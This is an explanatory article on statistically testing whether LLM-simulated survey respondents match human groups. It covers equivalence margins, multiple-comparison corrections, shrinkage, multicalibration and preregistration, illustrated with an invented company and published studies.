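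Averaging many runs of each twin removes the noise between runs, so even a weak resemblance between twin and person lowers the standard error a little. At the average correlation of 0.20 found in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, it would fall by about 2 percent at best. In two experiments that Shao and colleagues reconstructed, each simulated person was also based on a real respondent, but their intervals imply that the simulation's errors had almost the same standard errors as the human effects (about 0.03 standard deviations). Pairing is still worth doing when the twins already exist, since it requires no extra interviews, but the company shouldn't rely on it to justify a smaller human sample.

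### Simple intervals in small groups

All these calculations assume that the estimate is normally distributed and that its standard error is about right. Neither is guaranteed in small groups. Adu Bonsu simulated 1,000 samples at each of several group sizes and counted how often a simple 95 percent interval contained the true value. The interval contained it in 91.4 percent of samples with 10 patients, 92.9 percent with 25, and 94.5 percent with 50. These intervals were for an index of disagreement between clinical models, so the exact figures don't apply to acceptance rates.

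The problem can be much worse for acceptance rates. If 90 percent of a population accepts a reply, all 10 people in a sample will accept it about 35 percent of the time. The formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ then gives a standard error of zero, and a simulated figure of 100 percent would pass an equivalence test at any margin. A 95 percent interval calculated with this formula from 10 people contains the true 90 percent only about 65 percent of the time.

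The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, avoids this. When 10 out of 10 people accept, the 90 percent Wilson interval runs from 79 to 100 percent. The company can then check whether both ends lie within the margin of the simulated figure. For D's 40 percent, the interval runs from 32.3 to 48.2 percent, so a simulated 40 percent would still fail at ±8 because the upper end is 0.2 points outside the margin.

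### When a pass shows very little

A simulation can also pass because the test was easy. Shao and colleagues compare simulated treatment effects with a reference that always predicts no effect. It passes whenever

$$|b|+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{human}}<m ,$$

where $b$ is the measured human effect. Everything in this formula comes from the human study, so a researcher can find out before running the model whether "no effect" would pass. It will do so whenever the human data are precise and the effect is small.

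They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had released. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons between conditions. The no-effect reference passed on 42 of those 58. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but didn't respond to the treatments would be expected to pass on about 61, so the number of passes was no evidence that GPT-4 could predict anything.

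The other 16 passes were better evidence because the no-effect reference failed those comparisons. If GPT-4 had not responded to the treatments, only about 1.6 such results would be expected by chance. Shao and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing results from one of their own experiments, and they chose the margin for the archive retrospectively. But for margins from 0.15 to 0.30, the reference still passed between 59 and 83 percent of the comparisons that GPT-4 passed.

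Their own experiments show that an easy pass can be misleading. In one, a message told Americans that 79 percent of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. It changed people's intentions to speak up by only 0.007 standard deviations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted a similarly tiny change and passed at ±0.10. Two other models also passed, even though they predicted tiny changes in the wrong direction. The message had a much larger effect on people's beliefs about what others think, 0.351 standard deviations, but Sonnet predicted only 0.065.

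Shao and colleagues' check is easy to extend to the levels of different strata, though they do not do so themselves. For levels, the natural equivalent of "no effect" is a baseline that gives every group the pooled 60 percent. In the invented case, with the original 1,000 raters and 60 percent treated as a fixed number, the baseline's errors plus the floors are 13.8 points for A, 4.7 for B, 15.8 for C and 28.1 for D. With a margin of ±8 points, the baseline passes only in B.

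The simulation's two passes therefore mean different things. In group A it passed where the pooled figure failed, so the persona must have moved its answers in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. In group B it passed at 6.7, but the pooled figure passed more comfortably. No margin could have shown the simulation to be better there, because B's real acceptance rate happens to equal the pooled rate. To find out whether the simulation captures anything specific to weekly users, the company would have to test it on particular kinds of replies where those users differ from everyone else.

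## Testing many strata at once

The invented company has four groups, so it has four chances of a false alarm. Suppose its simulation were exactly right about everybody, and it tested each group's error against zero at the usual 5 percent level. It would still have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one significant error, because the human samples vary. With 20 groups, the chance would be 64 percent.

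Statisticians have several corrections for testing many groups at once. Which one the company needs, if any, depends on whether it wants to know if the error differs between groups, which groups the simulation gets wrong, or whether the simulation is good enough for every group.

### Does the error differ between groups?

A single test can answer this for all the groups together, so it needs no correction. It measures how far the stratum errors lie from their average, giving more weight to groups with smaller standard errors:

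$$Q=\sum_g\frac{(e_g-\bar e)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_g^2},\qquad \bar e=\frac{\sum_g e_g/\mathrm{SE}_g^2}{\sum_g 1/\mathrm{SE}_g^2}.$$

If the true error is the same in every group and the groups don't overlap, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus one. With four groups, it would average 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5 percent of the time. In the invented case, $\bar e$ is −0.3 points, and the four groups contribute 2.6, 0.7, 10.2 and 5.7, for a $Q$ of about 19.2. The p-value is about 0.0003, so the simulation's error clearly differs between groups. Group C has a slightly smaller error than group D but contributes more to $Q$ because it has twice as many raters.

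This test does not detect error that all the groups share. A simulation that was 12 points too low for everybody would have a $Q$ of zero. The test can also miss a failure in one small group. If the simulation had matched A, B and C exactly and been off by 12 points only for D, $Q$ would be 5.4 and the p-value 0.14. The company would be wrong to stop testing at that point, because a test of D alone gives a p-value of 0.014.

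### Which groups does the simulation get wrong?

To find the groups with real errors, the company divides each stratum error by its standard error and works out how often chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large. That frequency is the group's p-value. The company must then choose a family, the set of tests over which it limits false alarms jointly. Here the family is the four tests, one for each group.

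| Group (all figures invented) | Stratum error (points) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +11 | 0.0019 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| D | −12 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| A | −4 | 0.081 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| B | +2 | 0.48 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each p-value must be 0.0125 or lower to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests to 5 percent at most. Only C meets the limit. D has the largest error, but it also has the fewest raters, and its corrected interval runs from −24.2 to +0.2 points.

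Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer failures. The company sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. The second limit can be higher because, if C is a real failure, only the three other groups can produce a false alarm. D's 0.014 is below 0.0167, so D counts as a failure too. A's 0.081 is above 0.025, so the company stops there.

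The Benjamini-Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the groups the company declares wrong. The company sorts the p-values in the same way, but the limits are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 of 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that meets its own limit, then declares that group and every group with a smaller p-value wrong. D has the largest p-value that meets its limit, which is 0.025, so this method also picks out C and D.

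The choice of method can also change the results of real studies. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, use data from an American program for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Without a correction, the program's effect was statistically significant at seven sites. The Bonferroni correction reduced that to five, and controlling the false discovery rate reduced it to six.

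The choice of error rate can depend on which mistake does more harm. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider it worse to wrongly certify that a model does well enough for a group than to wrongly flag the group as one for which it does badly. They therefore limit the chance of issuing any false certificate, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate.

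They applied the flagging method to data on 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending. Holding the false discovery rate to 10 percent, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 that they examined. In each flagged group, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labeled high-risk appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above the share among all non-reoffenders.

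If the company set its flagging tolerance at its 8-point margin, it could flag neither C nor D, because their p-values would be about 0.20 and 0.21.

### Why a correction can favor the simulation

Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to declare a difference, so when the company tests for errors, the correction makes them harder to find. The more groups the company adds, the better the simulation looks. With three groups, the company would still have detected the error in D using Bonferroni. With four it misses that error, and with 27 it would also miss the one in C, although the answers from C's raters would be the same. A vendor who wanted a clean result could get one by adding groups and properly correcting for all of them.

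In an equivalence test, the simulation fails unless the data show that its error is within the margin, so correcting for multiple tests makes passing harder. Without a correction, the simulation passes in groups A and B at a margin of ±8 points. With a Bonferroni correction for four groups, the company has to add 2.24 standard errors to each group's error instead of 1.645. The sums rise to 9.1 points for A and 8.3 for B, both above the margin, so the simulation no longer passes in any group.

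If the company decides about each group separately, it can reasonably leave the equivalence tests uncorrected and accept a 5 percent risk of a false pass in each. If it wants to advertise a list of groups for which the simulation works, it should correct for the number of tests. Without correction, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 19 percent with four groups whose true errors are all exactly at the margin.

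Shao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same results. In one of the experiments they simulated, Geiger and colleagues told 3,361 people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots shared a view about climate change, then asked whether they intended to discuss the subject. Shao and colleagues measured how much the message's effect changed with people's earlier misjudgment of that number. This gradient was 0.036 among people and −0.032 in the simulation by Claude Sonnet 5.5, a difference of −0.068.

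Their family contained four tests of whether the simulation exaggerated a human effect or gradient, two for each of two experiments. The difference in the Geiger gradient had a p-value of 0.013 before Holm's correction and 0.051 after it, so none of the four tests showed an exaggeration. But the gradient failed its equivalence test (p = 0.144), which they did not correct. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.118 to −0.018, beyond their margin of ±0.10. A reader who saw only the corrected difference test might think that the simulation had matched the gradient.

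In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used a correction for multiple comparisons that made success harder, even though their test was not an equivalence test. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions on behalf of people who had taken an earlier survey in the Baltimore area, and checked whether the simulation correctly ranked the questions by how much two groups would differ. Their null hypothesis was that the simulated and human rankings were unrelated, so the simulation needed a significant result to succeed. Because they had planned comparisons for five ways of dividing people into groups, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01.

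The simulation met this limit for city and county residents (a rank correlation of 0.88), Black and White residents (0.68), and full-time workers and unemployed people (0.57). It failed for conservatives and liberals (0.08). Even with a strict limit, this isn't a demanding test of accuracy, because a ranking can be better than chance while individual gaps are badly wrong. The simulation predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but they actually kept them open longer, by 0.11.

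### Passing in every group

If the company will use the simulation only if it passes in every group, the company doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. It makes a mistake only if it accepts a simulation whose error in some group is at or beyond the margin. It would accept such a simulation only if the simulation passed in that group too, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Adding more groups can only lower this risk.

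Good simulations often fail when they must pass in every group. If a simulation has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of four separate groups, its chance of passing in all of them is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. To have an 80 percent chance overall, it needs about a 95 percent chance in each group. For a perfect simulation at a margin of ±8 points, that takes about 500 raters per group instead of 335. With eight groups, it would take about 580 per group, or more than 4,600 in total.

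The invented company has far fewer raters. With its original 1,000, no simulation can pass in every group, because none can pass in group D. If the company had recruited 250 people from each group, a perfect simulation would pass in every group only 19 percent of the time. The company should calculate this probability before adopting the rule, or it may end up rejecting almost any simulation it could buy.

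Testing the groups in a fixed order is less demanding. The company lists the groups before it sees the errors, then runs each equivalence test at the full 5 percent level until one fails. It may claim equivalence only for the groups that passed before the failure. This limits the chance of any false claim to 5 percent without a correction. A false claim can occur only if the first group on the list whose true error is at or beyond the margin passes its test, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening.

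When the groups are tested in the order A, B, C, D, the simulation passes in A and B and fails in C, so D is not tested. The company can claim both passes, which it could not have done under Bonferroni. If it had started with D because newcomers matter most, the simulation would have failed the first test and the company could claim nothing. Starting with the largest groups gives the best chance of some success, but even a long list of passes may leave out the people the company most wanted to know about.

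### When the same people belong to several groups

The company's four groups have no members in common. If it also tested men, women and three age bands, each rater would belong to three groups, and an unusually harsh set of older raters could affect several results at once. The Bonferroni correction would still limit false alarms, but it would be stricter than necessary. If two groups had exactly the same members, for example, there would be only one test, and an error of 1.96 standard errors would be significant, but under Bonferroni the threshold would be 2.24.

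Resampling can take the overlap into account:

1. Draw a new sample of 1,000 raters from the original 1,000, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Compute each group's error in the new sample, subtract the group's original error and divide by its standard error.
3. Record the largest result across all the groups, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value that only 5 percent of the recorded results exceed.

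A group's original error is then significant if it is more than that many standard errors from zero. The limit falls as the groups overlap more. The company's four groups don't overlap, so the limit is about 2.49, barely below Bonferroni's 2.50. D's error is 2.45 standard errors from zero, so it would still not be significant.

Cherian and Candès found that very small groups can make this maximum unstable, so their version gives those groups less influence on it. The method still needs a reasonably large sample. In their simulated data, bounds meant to hold for all groups at once 90 percent of the time did so 82 to 84 percent of the time with 100 observations and 88 to 91 percent of the time with 1,600.

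Cherian and Candès prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg method also works in large samples when the groups overlap and each outcome is yes or no, such as accepting or rejecting a reply. Their proof covers tests for errors in one direction against a fixed target, so it doesn't automatically apply when a company looks for errors in both directions.

### Deciding what belongs in one family

The number of tests grows quickly. If the company checks two models on three kinds of replies in four groups, it has 24 tests, and the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.0021. Comparing every pair of groups takes six comparisons for four groups and 45 for ten. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of categories within each attribute. They required at least 30 people in each group and an effective sample size of at least 20, meaning that after weighting, the answers had to be at least as informative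 as those of 20 equally weighted people. They found 1,268 real differences in a second survey, in addition to the 1,281 in the Pew survey.

Researchers often overlook tests that their software runs automatically. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) examined papers published in six psychology journals in 2010, looking for analyses that cross several factors, such as age and sex. With three factors, such an analysis runs seven tests: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors, and one for the combination of all three. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 30 percent. Almost none of the papers corrected for the number of tests.

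A sensible family contains the tests that could support the same claim. If the company will use one model and wants to know which groups it gets wrong, the family is the tests for the four groups. If it tries ten models and advertises the one that passed, it has had ten chances to get a pass by luck, so the family must include the tests of all ten models unless the company tests the chosen model on new raters. If the claim is about how often a simulation reproduces real differences, as in Wang and colleagues' study, the result is a single percentage, so there is no list of test results to correct. The company would still need to allow for the same people appearing in many of the comparisons.

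The choice of which tests to correct together can decide the result. If Shao and colleagues had treated each experiment as a separate family of two tests, the corrected p-value for the Geiger gradient would have been about 0.026 instead of 0.051, and they would have reported an exaggeration. They had good reason not to regroup the tests afterwards, since they had registered a single family of four. That family covered only their primary model and excluded eight further outcomes, which they had registered as descriptive.

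With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the effect of a larger family depends on the other tests' results. Suppose the company added 16 tests that found no error. D would then have the second-smallest of 20 p-values and a limit of 0.005, so the method would no longer flag it. If the company instead added 16 tests that found clear errors, D would rank eighteenth and its limit would rise to 0.045. This explains why the correction made little difference in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which applied the correction to all combinations of question and attribute, separately for each model and style of prompt. Nearly every combination showed an exaggeration beyond chance, so the limits stayed close to 0.05.

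Leaving a group out of the family of tests does not show that the group has no gap. Roy and colleagues corrected their tests across 16 diseases and 15 patient attributes. The largest gaps were in groups that combined two attributes, such as race and insurance, but they did not test these groups. Because some of the combined groups had only 30 to 45 patients and the researchers had not set a minimum size in advance, they report those gaps without claiming them as findings.

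### Pulling noisy groups towards the average

Gelman and colleagues object to the whole approach because an effect is almost never exactly zero, so they think it makes little sense to organize an analysis around avoiding false claims that an effect isn't zero. They worry more about getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size. They recommend using a multilevel model instead of widening the intervals. The model treats the groups' true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the center, with the noisiest estimates pulled most strongly.

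Suppose the simulation's true errors have a center of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$ between groups. The model's estimate for a group, and the standard deviation that describes its remaining uncertainty, are then

$$\hat e_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_g^2}\,e_g,\qquad \mathrm{sd}_g=\frac{\tau\,\mathrm{SE}_g}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}_g^2}} .$$

| Group (all figures invented, in points) | Measured error | Estimate, $\tau$ = 5 | 90% interval, $\tau$ = 5 | Estimate, $\tau$ = 7.3 |
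|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3.3 | −6.7 to +0.1 | −3.6 |
| B | +2 | +1.5 | −2.5 to +5.6 | +1.7 |
| C | +11 | +7.3 | +2.6 to +12.1 | +8.9 |
| D | −12 | −6.1 | −11.9 to −0.4 | −8.3 |

With a $\tau$ of 5 points, D's estimated error shrinks from −12 to −6.1, which is inside the margin of 8. But its interval still reaches almost to −12, so the simulation does not pass in D. Under the model, the chance that D's true error lies inside the margin is about 70 percent. A company that reported only the shrunken estimates would wrongly suggest that the simulation was good enough for all four groups.

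The result also depends heavily on $\tau$. A common estimate, based on how far $Q$ exceeds its expected value of 3, gives 7.3 points here. With that value, the estimates for C and D are both outside the margin, and the chance that D's true error is inside it falls to about 47 percent. Four groups are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely, so the company should report results for several values of $\tau$.

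There is good evidence that shrinkage helps when the model is right. Gelman and colleagues simulated studies of a coaching program in eight schools, with true effects that varied by 5 points and standard errors of 9 to 18. Uncorrected tests found a significant difference between at least one pair of schools in 47 percent of the studies, compared with 5 percent for the multilevel model. The differences they found had the right sign 63 percent of the time for the uncorrected tests and 89 percent for the multilevel model, which found far fewer. Shrinkage can also lead to more findings than other corrections. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, which differ a great deal, the multilevel model found more clear differences than tests corrected for the false discovery rate.

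But in the school simulations, the true effects came from the kind of distribution that the model assumes. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its calculations also require the assumed distribution, as well as the model of the data, to be correct. In *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, Gelman (2014) jokes that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons, and points to a later article on how they can cause trouble even when a researcher isn't fishing for results.

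In the invented case, the assumption is doubtful for the group that matters most. The company chose D partly because it expected the simulation to do badly there, yet the model treats D like any other group. If D's true error is −12, the estimate with a $\tau$ of 5 will average about −6, however many times the company repeats the survey with 100 raters. Gelman and colleagues note that a model can pull each group's estimate towards a value predicted from the group's characteristics instead of a common average. That could help in a study with dozens of groups, but four are too few to fit the prediction. The company is better off basing its verdicts on the measured errors and reporting the shrunken ones as additional estimates.

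### Auditing very many groups

Some methods promise accuracy for thousands of overlapping groups. The best known is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). It applies to models that predict probabilities. Among the people in a group for whom the model predicts a 70 percent chance of acceptance, about 70 percent should accept, and the same should hold for every other predicted value and every group in a chosen collection. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for a person and reply $x$, and $y$ is 1 when the person accepts, the requirement for every group $G$ and prediction $v$ is roughly

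$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-f(x)\mid x\in G,\ f(x)=v\,]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement than multicalibration. It requires predictions to be right only on average in each group, which is the same as keeping every stratum error small. Multicalibration also rules out a simulation that is too lenient about popular replies and too strict about unpopular ones, even if those errors cancel and the stratum error is zero.

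The collection can't include every possible group. As Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out, that would essentially require perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. They therefore restrict the guarantee to groups that a reasonably simple computation can identify. According to *ShakyPrepend* (2026), algorithms for both requirements repeatedly search for the group with the worst violation and correct the predictions for it.

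The amount of data such an algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so going from 4 groups to 1,024 multiplies that part of the requirement by five. The tolerated error, $\varepsilon$, has a larger effect. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the required sample grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many human answers, compared with four times as many to halve the standard error of a single group's average.

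Small groups remain a problem because the sample must be large enough in every combination of group and predicted value, as *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) explains. If the company sorted the answers of D's 100 raters into ten levels of predicted acceptance, it would have about 10 people at each level, with standard errors of around 15 points.

These algorithms also produce a corrected model, but the company wants to know how good its existing simulation is. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that estimating an existing model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated model.

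The resampling method of Cherian and Candès is closer to what the company needs, because it tests an existing model without changing it. It can even cover infinitely many groups, such as all age ranges, if simple rules define them. In one demonstration, they tested prediction ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, using 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input that ran from 0 to 5. With 4,000 observations, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2 percent of the time in every interval of length 1. In another test, with simulated data, the method certified only 15 percent of the groups that should have passed with 100 observations, and 71 percent with 1,600.

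## Preregistering the comparison

A researcher preregisters a study by publishing a dated plan of its hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then tell the planned tests from those the researcher thought of after seeing the results. This has long been required for clinical trials. Many psychologists adopted it after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies and found significant results in only 36 percent of the repeats, compared with 97 percent of the originals.

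Simulations need preregistration even more than human studies do because simulated answers are so easy to replace. If the invented company dislikes its human results, it has to recruit new raters, but it can reword a prompt and regenerate every simulated answer the same afternoon. Horton and colleagues argued instead in 2023 that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that expense used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and that without this limit researchers need a registered plan more.

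To show how much researchers' choices can affect a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro used 2,430 versions of the test, varying the model, the prompt and the handling of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

### How much the configuration matters

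The configuration is the full set of choices that produce the simulated answers, including the model version, the prompt and the content of the personas. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) reports two studies of how much these choices change a simulation's agreement with people.

The first used 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people in 252 configurations, which combined nine models with different settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three levels of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions between requests.

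The results varied widely. On the just-world scale, the rank correlation between people's scores and their simulated scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The simulated correlation closest to the human one, 0.24, came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). With the same prompt and personas, the correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

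Some of this is noise, because a correlation among 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1 and Cummins ran each configuration only once. But noise alone would rarely produce so wide a range, and the range was the same among configurations run at temperature zero, where answers vary least between runs.

Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to reproduce the correlation between the scales less accurately. How well a configuration matched the distribution of answers on one scale also only weakly predicted how well it matched the distribution on the other.

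The second study repeated part of the 2023 work by Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 most of a person's answers to a US election survey and had it predict the one left out. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, both among people and in the simulation. The two sets of values correlated at 0.72.

Cummins repeated this for 500 respondents with 66 configurations. Thirteen gave too few usable answers, because some models returned refusals when asked to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Without those three questions, all 66 were usable, and the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. A researcher could therefore have reported a good or a useless simulation from the same human data, depending on the configuration.

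Most of these models are now old, and Cummins pools all respondents. A more recent comparison shows that the choice of model can also change the results for a single group. Pew Research Center simulated the same 6,700 Americans with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and with Claude Opus 4.6. The average errors were similar, at 13.3 and 11.4 points. But among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 88 percent of the GPT twins approved of him very strongly, compared with 46 percent of the Opus twins and 65 percent of the real voters. Among Republicans, 74 percent of the real respondents and 85 percent of the Opus twins had a favorable view of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., while 63 percent of the GPT twins had an unfavorable view.

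### Choosing the configuration with the best pooled fit

Suppose the invented company tried a short prompt and a long prompt before it settled on the simulation used so far.

| Group (all figures invented, in points) | Error, short prompt | Error, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −4 |
| B | −3 | +2 |
| C | −2 | +11 |
| D | −3 | −12 |
| Everyone | −2.8 | 0 |

The company chose the long prompt because its pooled error was zero. The short prompt is slightly too strict for everybody, so its errors don't cancel, but it is much better for C and D. At a margin of ±8 points it would have passed in A, B and C, while the long prompt passes only in A and B. (With 100 raters, no simulation can pass in D.)

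A company that wants accurate estimates for each group should choose a prompt using a measure that doesn't let errors in different groups cancel. One such measure, the weighted mean absolute stratum error, is 2.8 points for the short prompt and 5.6 for the long one, so using it would have led to the better choice, the short prompt. The company should decide how it will choose before it compares any prompts.

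### What to lock

The plan has to be specific enough for a stranger to run the comparison from it. The invented company might register the entries below.

| Item | Entry (invented) | What the company can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Strata and merging rules | Daily, weekly, rare and non-users, never merged; age bands within them merge below 50 raters | Redraw the groups until opposite errors cancel |
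| Measures | Error in the acceptance rate; variance ratio for each reply as a secondary measure | Switch to the measure that looks best |
| Margin | ±8 points in every group, in both directions | Widen the margin, or ignore errors in one direction |
| Family and correction | Four equivalence tests, each at 5 percent, uncorrected | Add or remove tests to change the result |
| Decision rule | Use the simulation only for groups in which it passes | Fall back on the pooled result |
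| Model version and date | The provider's full version name and the dates of all runs | Switch models, or miss an update |
| Prompts | The complete text, including standing instructions | Reword the prompt until the fit improves |
| Persona content | Age, sex, education and chatbot use | Add or drop details that move one group |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, fixed limit on length | Adjust the randomness |
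| Number of draws | 50 answers per persona and reply, averaged | Keep a lucky run |
| Refusals and missing answers | One retry, then missing; a group fails if more than 5 percent are missing | Discard inconvenient answers |

Some seemingly minor technical items, such as the number of draws, can change a verdict. If the company draws 100 simulated answers for group D and the model's true rate is 28 percent, the result has a standard error of 4.5 points. The highest of ten such runs would typically be about 35 percent, and reporting only that run would cut the apparent error from 12 points to 5.

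Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose that in 100 responses for group D, the model accepts 28 times, rejects 57 times and refuses to answer 15 times. The acceptance rate is 28 percent if the company counts refusals as rejections and 33 percent if it drops them. In the second study by Cummins, the configuration with the highest correlation, 0.84, gave complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people. Among configurations with complete answers for at least 100 people, the highest correlation was 0.78. The plan should also cover human raters who skip a question.

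Vaccaro recommends that researchers record the date they used the model, because a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. The preregistration should include the prompt word for word, since even small changes in format can affect the answers. Researchers should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Otherwise a company could test fifty prompts, register the best one, and appear to have predicted its success. The company could still lie about this, but lying would be riskier if it also had to publish its raw outputs.

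### Tuning, locking and testing once

The company needs separate sets of human data for developing its prompts and testing the result. It tunes the configuration on the development data, locks the plan, and then runs the comparison once on people it has held out.

Cummins tried a version of this by splitting the people in each study into random halves. In the first study, the best configuration missed the correlation between the two scales by 0.003 in the half used to choose it, and by 0.381 in the other half. In the second study, agreement with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The difference in sample size probably explains much of this. The first study had 85 people, so each half had about 42, and a correlation among 42 people has a standard error of about 0.15. When more than 200 configurations are compared with so noisy a number, one of them will come very close by luck.

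If the invented company tuned on half its raters, testing on the other 500 would raise the precision floor to 8.2 points for C and 11.4 for D, so only A and B could pass at ±8. It would do better to tune on a small extra sample, say 50 raters from each group, and keep all 1,000 for the test. Fifty raters are enough to reject a prompt that is 20 points off, but not to choose between two prompts that differ by 3 points.

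If the simulation will judge new replies, the test should include new replies as well as new people. Suppose the company broke the rules and tried prompts on its 1,000 raters until one passed. For the replies those raters judged, the risk of a false pass would rise from 5 percent to at most 10 percent per group, however many prompts the company tried, assuming enough draws to remove the simulation's own noise. This is because a group's 90 percent interval contains the true human figure nine times out of ten, and when it does, no prompt can pass falsely in that group. But the winning prompt might suit those particular replies by accident, and the test would not detect this.

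The Pew Research Center study followed part of this order. Its researchers tried out configurations on the January survey, rerunning the simulation for several weeks after fieldwork ended. They began simulating the March and April surveys the day after each one closed. The average error was 11.4 points in January and 12.4 across all three surveys, so it must have been higher on average in the later two. Tuning on the January survey could explain the difference, but the questions also differed. All three surveys used the same panel, so the later ones tested the simulation on new questions more than on new people. The later simulations also began after the human answers were in, so their timing alone could not rule out adjustments made to fit those answers.

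### When the human answers already exist

Many comparisons use published surveys because new ones are expensive. This lets the researcher choose margins and measures while knowing the human results. Those results may also be in the model's training data. Hullman and colleagues list memorization among the threats to this kind of validation, since a model trained on the results can repeat them without being able to predict anything new. Memorization could also make the simulation look more accurate for some groups than for others, because published tables usually break opinions down by party, age and sex, and seldom by something like chatbot use.

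Researchers can test for memorization, though not conclusively. Shao and colleagues preregistered such a test when they simulated two published experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized one of the experiments in all 20 attempts, but it never reproduced the published norm when asked without a persona. This rules out the simplest kind of recall, but the model could still have learned roughly how the experiment turned out without being able to give the number.

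The safest approach is to register the simulated answers before anyone collects the human ones. Bafna and colleagues did this for the 22 new questions in their Baltimore survey. They registered every prediction, test and threshold on July 8, 2026, before the fieldwork, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen the answers. The invented company could do the same by simulating its panel before its 1,000 raters see any replies. It could not then rerun the model after seeing the human results, and it wouldn't matter if the provider withdrew the model in the meantime.

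### Preregistered tests by group

The Baltimore study is also the best example of planned tests by group. Bafna and colleagues registered six hypotheses about how well the simulation would rank the questions. Four were the comparisons between groups described earlier, and the other two concerned the average answer and the variance. The simulation succeeded on four of the six, failing on the variance and on the gap between conservatives and liberals.

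They also ran two versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on earlier surveys. One succeeded on five hypotheses and the other on all six. Without a registered plan, a researcher could have presented the six-out-of-six result as the main one. Because they had registered the original model as the main test, their main result was four out of six.

Even so, the plan included a test that was hard to pass. Conservatives and liberals answered most of the questions so similarly that much of the human ranking of the gaps between them was noise. The rankings from two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of only 0.35, though the simulation's 0.08 was still lower.

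A larger preregistered study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), did not include the groups in its planned tests. It covers the 19 digital-twin studies mentioned earlier. Peng, Gui and colleagues registered all 164 outcomes and the basic measures of accuracy, but no hypotheses about how well the twins would do. After a Bonferroni correction across the outcomes, the average answers of people and twins differed significantly on 105 of them.

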